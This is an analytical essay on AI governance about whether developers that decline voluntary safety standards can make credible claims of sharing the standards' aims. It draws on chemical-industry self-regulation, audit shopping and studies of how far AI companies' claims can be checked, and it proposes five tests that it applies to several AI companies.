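Unlike a bare claim, an outside check is harder for weak developers to pass than for strong ones. Suppose 60 strong and 70 weak developers decline the standard, and each lets an outsider examine what it does instead. If 90% of the strong developers and 20% of the weak ones pass, that makes 54 strong and 14 weak, so a developer that passes has a 79% chance of being strong.

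| What outsiders know about a developer | Strong | Weak | Chance that it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| It refused, and secrecy deters few strong developers | 20 | 70 | 22% |
| It refused, and secrecy deters many strong developers | 60 | 70 | 46% |
| It also says that it shares the aims, as all refusers do | 60 | 70 | 46% |
| It also passes an outside check | 54 | 14 | 79% |
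| It also fails the check | 6 | 56 | 10% |

An audit loses much of its value if the developer can shop around. Suppose a developer may hire three auditors and publish only a pass. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, a weak developer now has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, and the earlier 79% figure falls to 64%, even though no auditor has become more lenient. Dranove and Jin describe the same effect in credit ratings, where shopping and selective disclosure can inflate published ratings even if each agency is unbiased.

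Unlike in the example, real developers don't divide into two types, and checking their practices doesn't reveal their motives. A company could run an excellent safety programme purely to avoid lawsuits. For most purposes this doesn't matter, because the public needs to know about the practices more than the motives.

### What happened to unverified commitments

In the example, a promise that nobody checks is worth nothing if weak companies make it as readily as strong ones. The chemical industry is a real test of this because the American government collects data on its pollution.

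The chemical industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion of chemical companies had collapsed during the decade, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify an amount. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress each year, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

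*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. The study used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with. Afterwards they improved no faster than companies outside the programme, and in some calculations more slowly. The slower improvement was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm.

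Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress since joining. Only the comparison with non-members shows that joining probably wasn't the cause. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made dirty and clean companies look alike. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

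The programme may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that participation cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%, though another of their methods gave an effect less than a quarter as large. Companies have a strong reason of their own to prevent explosions, which damage their plants, whereas most of the harm from their pollution falls on neighbours. Perhaps voluntary codes work better where members already have such a reason to follow them.

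According to the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 it required members to get outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants over the period 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions.

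That result is a problem for the view that an outside check is enough. The most likely explanation is that certifiers looked at how a company managed its environmental work, and a company with a well-organized management system can still run a plant that pollutes heavily. Clean and dirty companies therefore probably passed at similar rates. The audits planned in Illinois, which will check developers against their own safety frameworks, could have the same problem.

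King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice showed the government regulator its assessment of a member. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

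For AI, the closest equivalent is a set of eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, separate from the accord of September 2026. They covered subjects such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split them into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 signatories. A company got a point on a question only if documents it had itself published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

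The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple, which had signed only that July, came last with 13%. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The main text of the paper gives 22.9%, but no figure above 21% is possible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Describing how a company guards its weights could also help a thief. Other scores are generous: a company that doesn't make images or audio got full marks for watermarking them, and Meta got a point for protecting children despite encryption that hides abuse on its platforms. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how far the companies kept their word, though a much better one of how far the public could tell whether they had.

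Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies, whereas members of Responsible Care performed worse than non-members. The two results are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues measured what companies published, while King and Lenox measured emissions. The Forum's members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports.

Individual claims are no easier to check. Chaudhury's 2026 study, *From Claim to Check*, examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. An outsider clearly could for 21% of them, or about 13 claims. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, missing details of how the developer ran a test, and lack of access to the material needed to repeat it. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule assessed a different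 set of 412 claims in model descriptions and benchmark reports, and judged 38% of them well supported, but only 26% of the claims about safety. An unverifiable claim can be true, but a careless developer could have made most of the same claims.

### Five tests for a claim

A company that has declined a standard but says it shares the standard's aims can make that claim more believable by doing things that would be difficult or expensive for a company that didn't mean it. Five questions can help identify such actions.

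1. *Does it name the clauses it declines?* "We support independent evaluation" is compatible with any conduct. "We don't let evaluators publish without our approval" is something that an evaluator can confirm or contradict. Phrases like "aligned with" the standard hide the difference, which is why the investment reporting standards ban them.
2. *Does it give a reason for each?* A reason attached to a clause can become out of date. If a developer refuses a particular test because it would expose its model, and someone then shows how to run the test inside a sealed computer, the developer has to change its policy or find another reason.
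3. *Does it offer a substitute for each?* A company that wants what a clause is for, and objects only to the method, should have another method in mind. One that rejects publication without approval could let a neutral referee rule on redactions.
4. *Can an outsider check the substitute?* The check has to concern the thing the clause was meant to protect, as the chemical industry's certificates seem not to have done, and the company shouldn't be able to discard results it dislikes. It also needs a competent checker. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data, and that rules shouldn't demand disclosures nobody can verify.
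5. *Does breaking the claim cost anything?* The cost might be a fine, a lost certificate, or an evaluator who is free to tell the public. Without one, a company can make the promise sincerely and drop it when a competitor gets ahead.

Naming the declined clauses and giving reasons are weaker evidence than the other three, because a weak company with a good lawyer can do both. If 70% of the strong refusers in the example explain themselves clause by clause, and 50% of the weak ones do, such an explanation raises the chance that a company is strong only from 46% to 55%. But without a list of the declined clauses, nobody would know which substitutes to ask for.

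### The tests applied

The table applies these questions to the main cases in which a developer declined a standard. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presented its programme as a reply to the evaluators' open letter of September 2026, so their rows compare what each company offered with the letter's requests.

| Case | Names the clauses | Reason for each | Substitute for each | Outsiders can check it | Costly to break |
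|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, dam guidelines | Yes, subject by subject | Yes, for the main differences | Partly; no equivalent of consent or enforceable contracts | Partly; its Inspection Panel investigates complaints | Partly; a breach can lead to an investigation |
| Four American banks, Equator Principles | No | No; general reasons or none | In-house policies, described generally | Barely; the public reports appear to have stopped | No known penalty |
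| Meta, EU Code | No; rejects the whole | No; two general objections | Not public | The European Commission can, the public can't | Yes; fines under the AI Act |
| xAI, two chapters of the EU Code | By chapter only | Partly; clearest on copyright | Not public | The European Commission can, the public can't | Yes; fines under the AI Act |
| Anthropic, evaluators' letter (METR's terms) | Partly; lists what METR can't see | Partly | Partly; METR may challenge redactions in public | Yes, through METR | Partly; METR can publicise a dispute |
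| OpenAI, evaluators' letter | Partly | Partly | Partly; OpenAI can attest to what staff tell assessors | Partly, through four assessors with narrow tasks | Partly; assessors can disclose redactions |

The World Bank was the most candid of these organisations. It published a specific comparison, so a reader can believe that it shared the Commission's values on participation but doubt that it shared them on consent, at least before the Bank's own consent rule of 2016.

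The four banks' claim is the least credible. They may still be applying the principles exactly as before, but their wording would also fit if they had stopped.

When Meta announced that it would not sign the Code, it attacked the Code and doesn't seem to have claimed to share its aims, so there was no claim to test. Meta did endorse outside auditing when it signed the White House accord, and that endorsement can be partly tested once Meta names its auditor.

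Anthropic's answers depend on the evaluator. METR has already used the check to say something unwelcome, in its October review. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier need permission to publish, so their answer under outside checking would be "No".

The main weakness of OpenAI's substitutes is that no assessor will examine whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. On that subject, its claim to share the evaluators' aims still rests on its word.

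Adding up the answers in each row would be a mistake. A company could name every clause it declined, explain each refusal and submit its substitutes to a rigorous check, and so score well even if those substitutes were far weaker than the standard. The tests show only whether outsiders can find out what a company does instead, so someone still has to judge whether that is good enough.

### When a signature deserves less trust than a refusal

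The discussion so far has held developers to the standard and asked those that declined it to explain themselves. Critics of voluntary codes could fairly object that this is too easy on signatories. Responsible Care's members had all adopted its codes, yet they were the dirtier companies. Signatories of the Equator Principles financed projects for which BankTrack found no evidence of consultation or a complaints procedure. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) describes a similar case, in which large online platforms made commitments on working with fact-checkers under the EU's code on disinformation. A survey in 21 EU countries found that fact-checkers remained marginal and had little idea whether their work affected the platforms' decisions.

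A hypothetical example supports the objection. Suppose that signing a standard brings good publicity and no checks, so 80 of 100 strong developers sign, and so do 70 of 100 weak ones. A signatory then has a 53% chance of being strong. The refusers are 20 strong and 30 weak developers. If one of them submits its substitute to the outside check described earlier and passes, its chance of being strong is 75%, so it deserves more trust than a signatory.

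This is probably right, and it means that a list of signatories is a poor guide to which AI companies are safe. But it depends on the check being as good as the example assumes, which it might not be. A company that declines a standard and designs its own substitute can leave out its weakest area. Because each substitute is different, companies are harder to compare, and the very few qualified evaluators have more to learn. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don't Trust the Process* that dishonest developers can exploit loopholes in technical verification to win trust they don't deserve.

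Even disclosing an auditor's conflicts of interest can backfire. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that people don't discount biased advice enough after a disclosure, and that advisers may feel free to exaggerate more after disclosing a bias. AEF-1 relies heavily on such disclosures, so it would be worth testing whether readers of evaluation reports react the same way.

Outsiders can also check the signatories. If the 150 developers that signed in the last example face the same check, 72 strong and 14 weak ones pass, so a signatory that passes has an 84% chance of being strong. A refuser that passed had a 75% chance, so signing is some evidence that a developer is strong. Passing the check is much better evidence, since it raises a signatory's chance from 53% to 84%.
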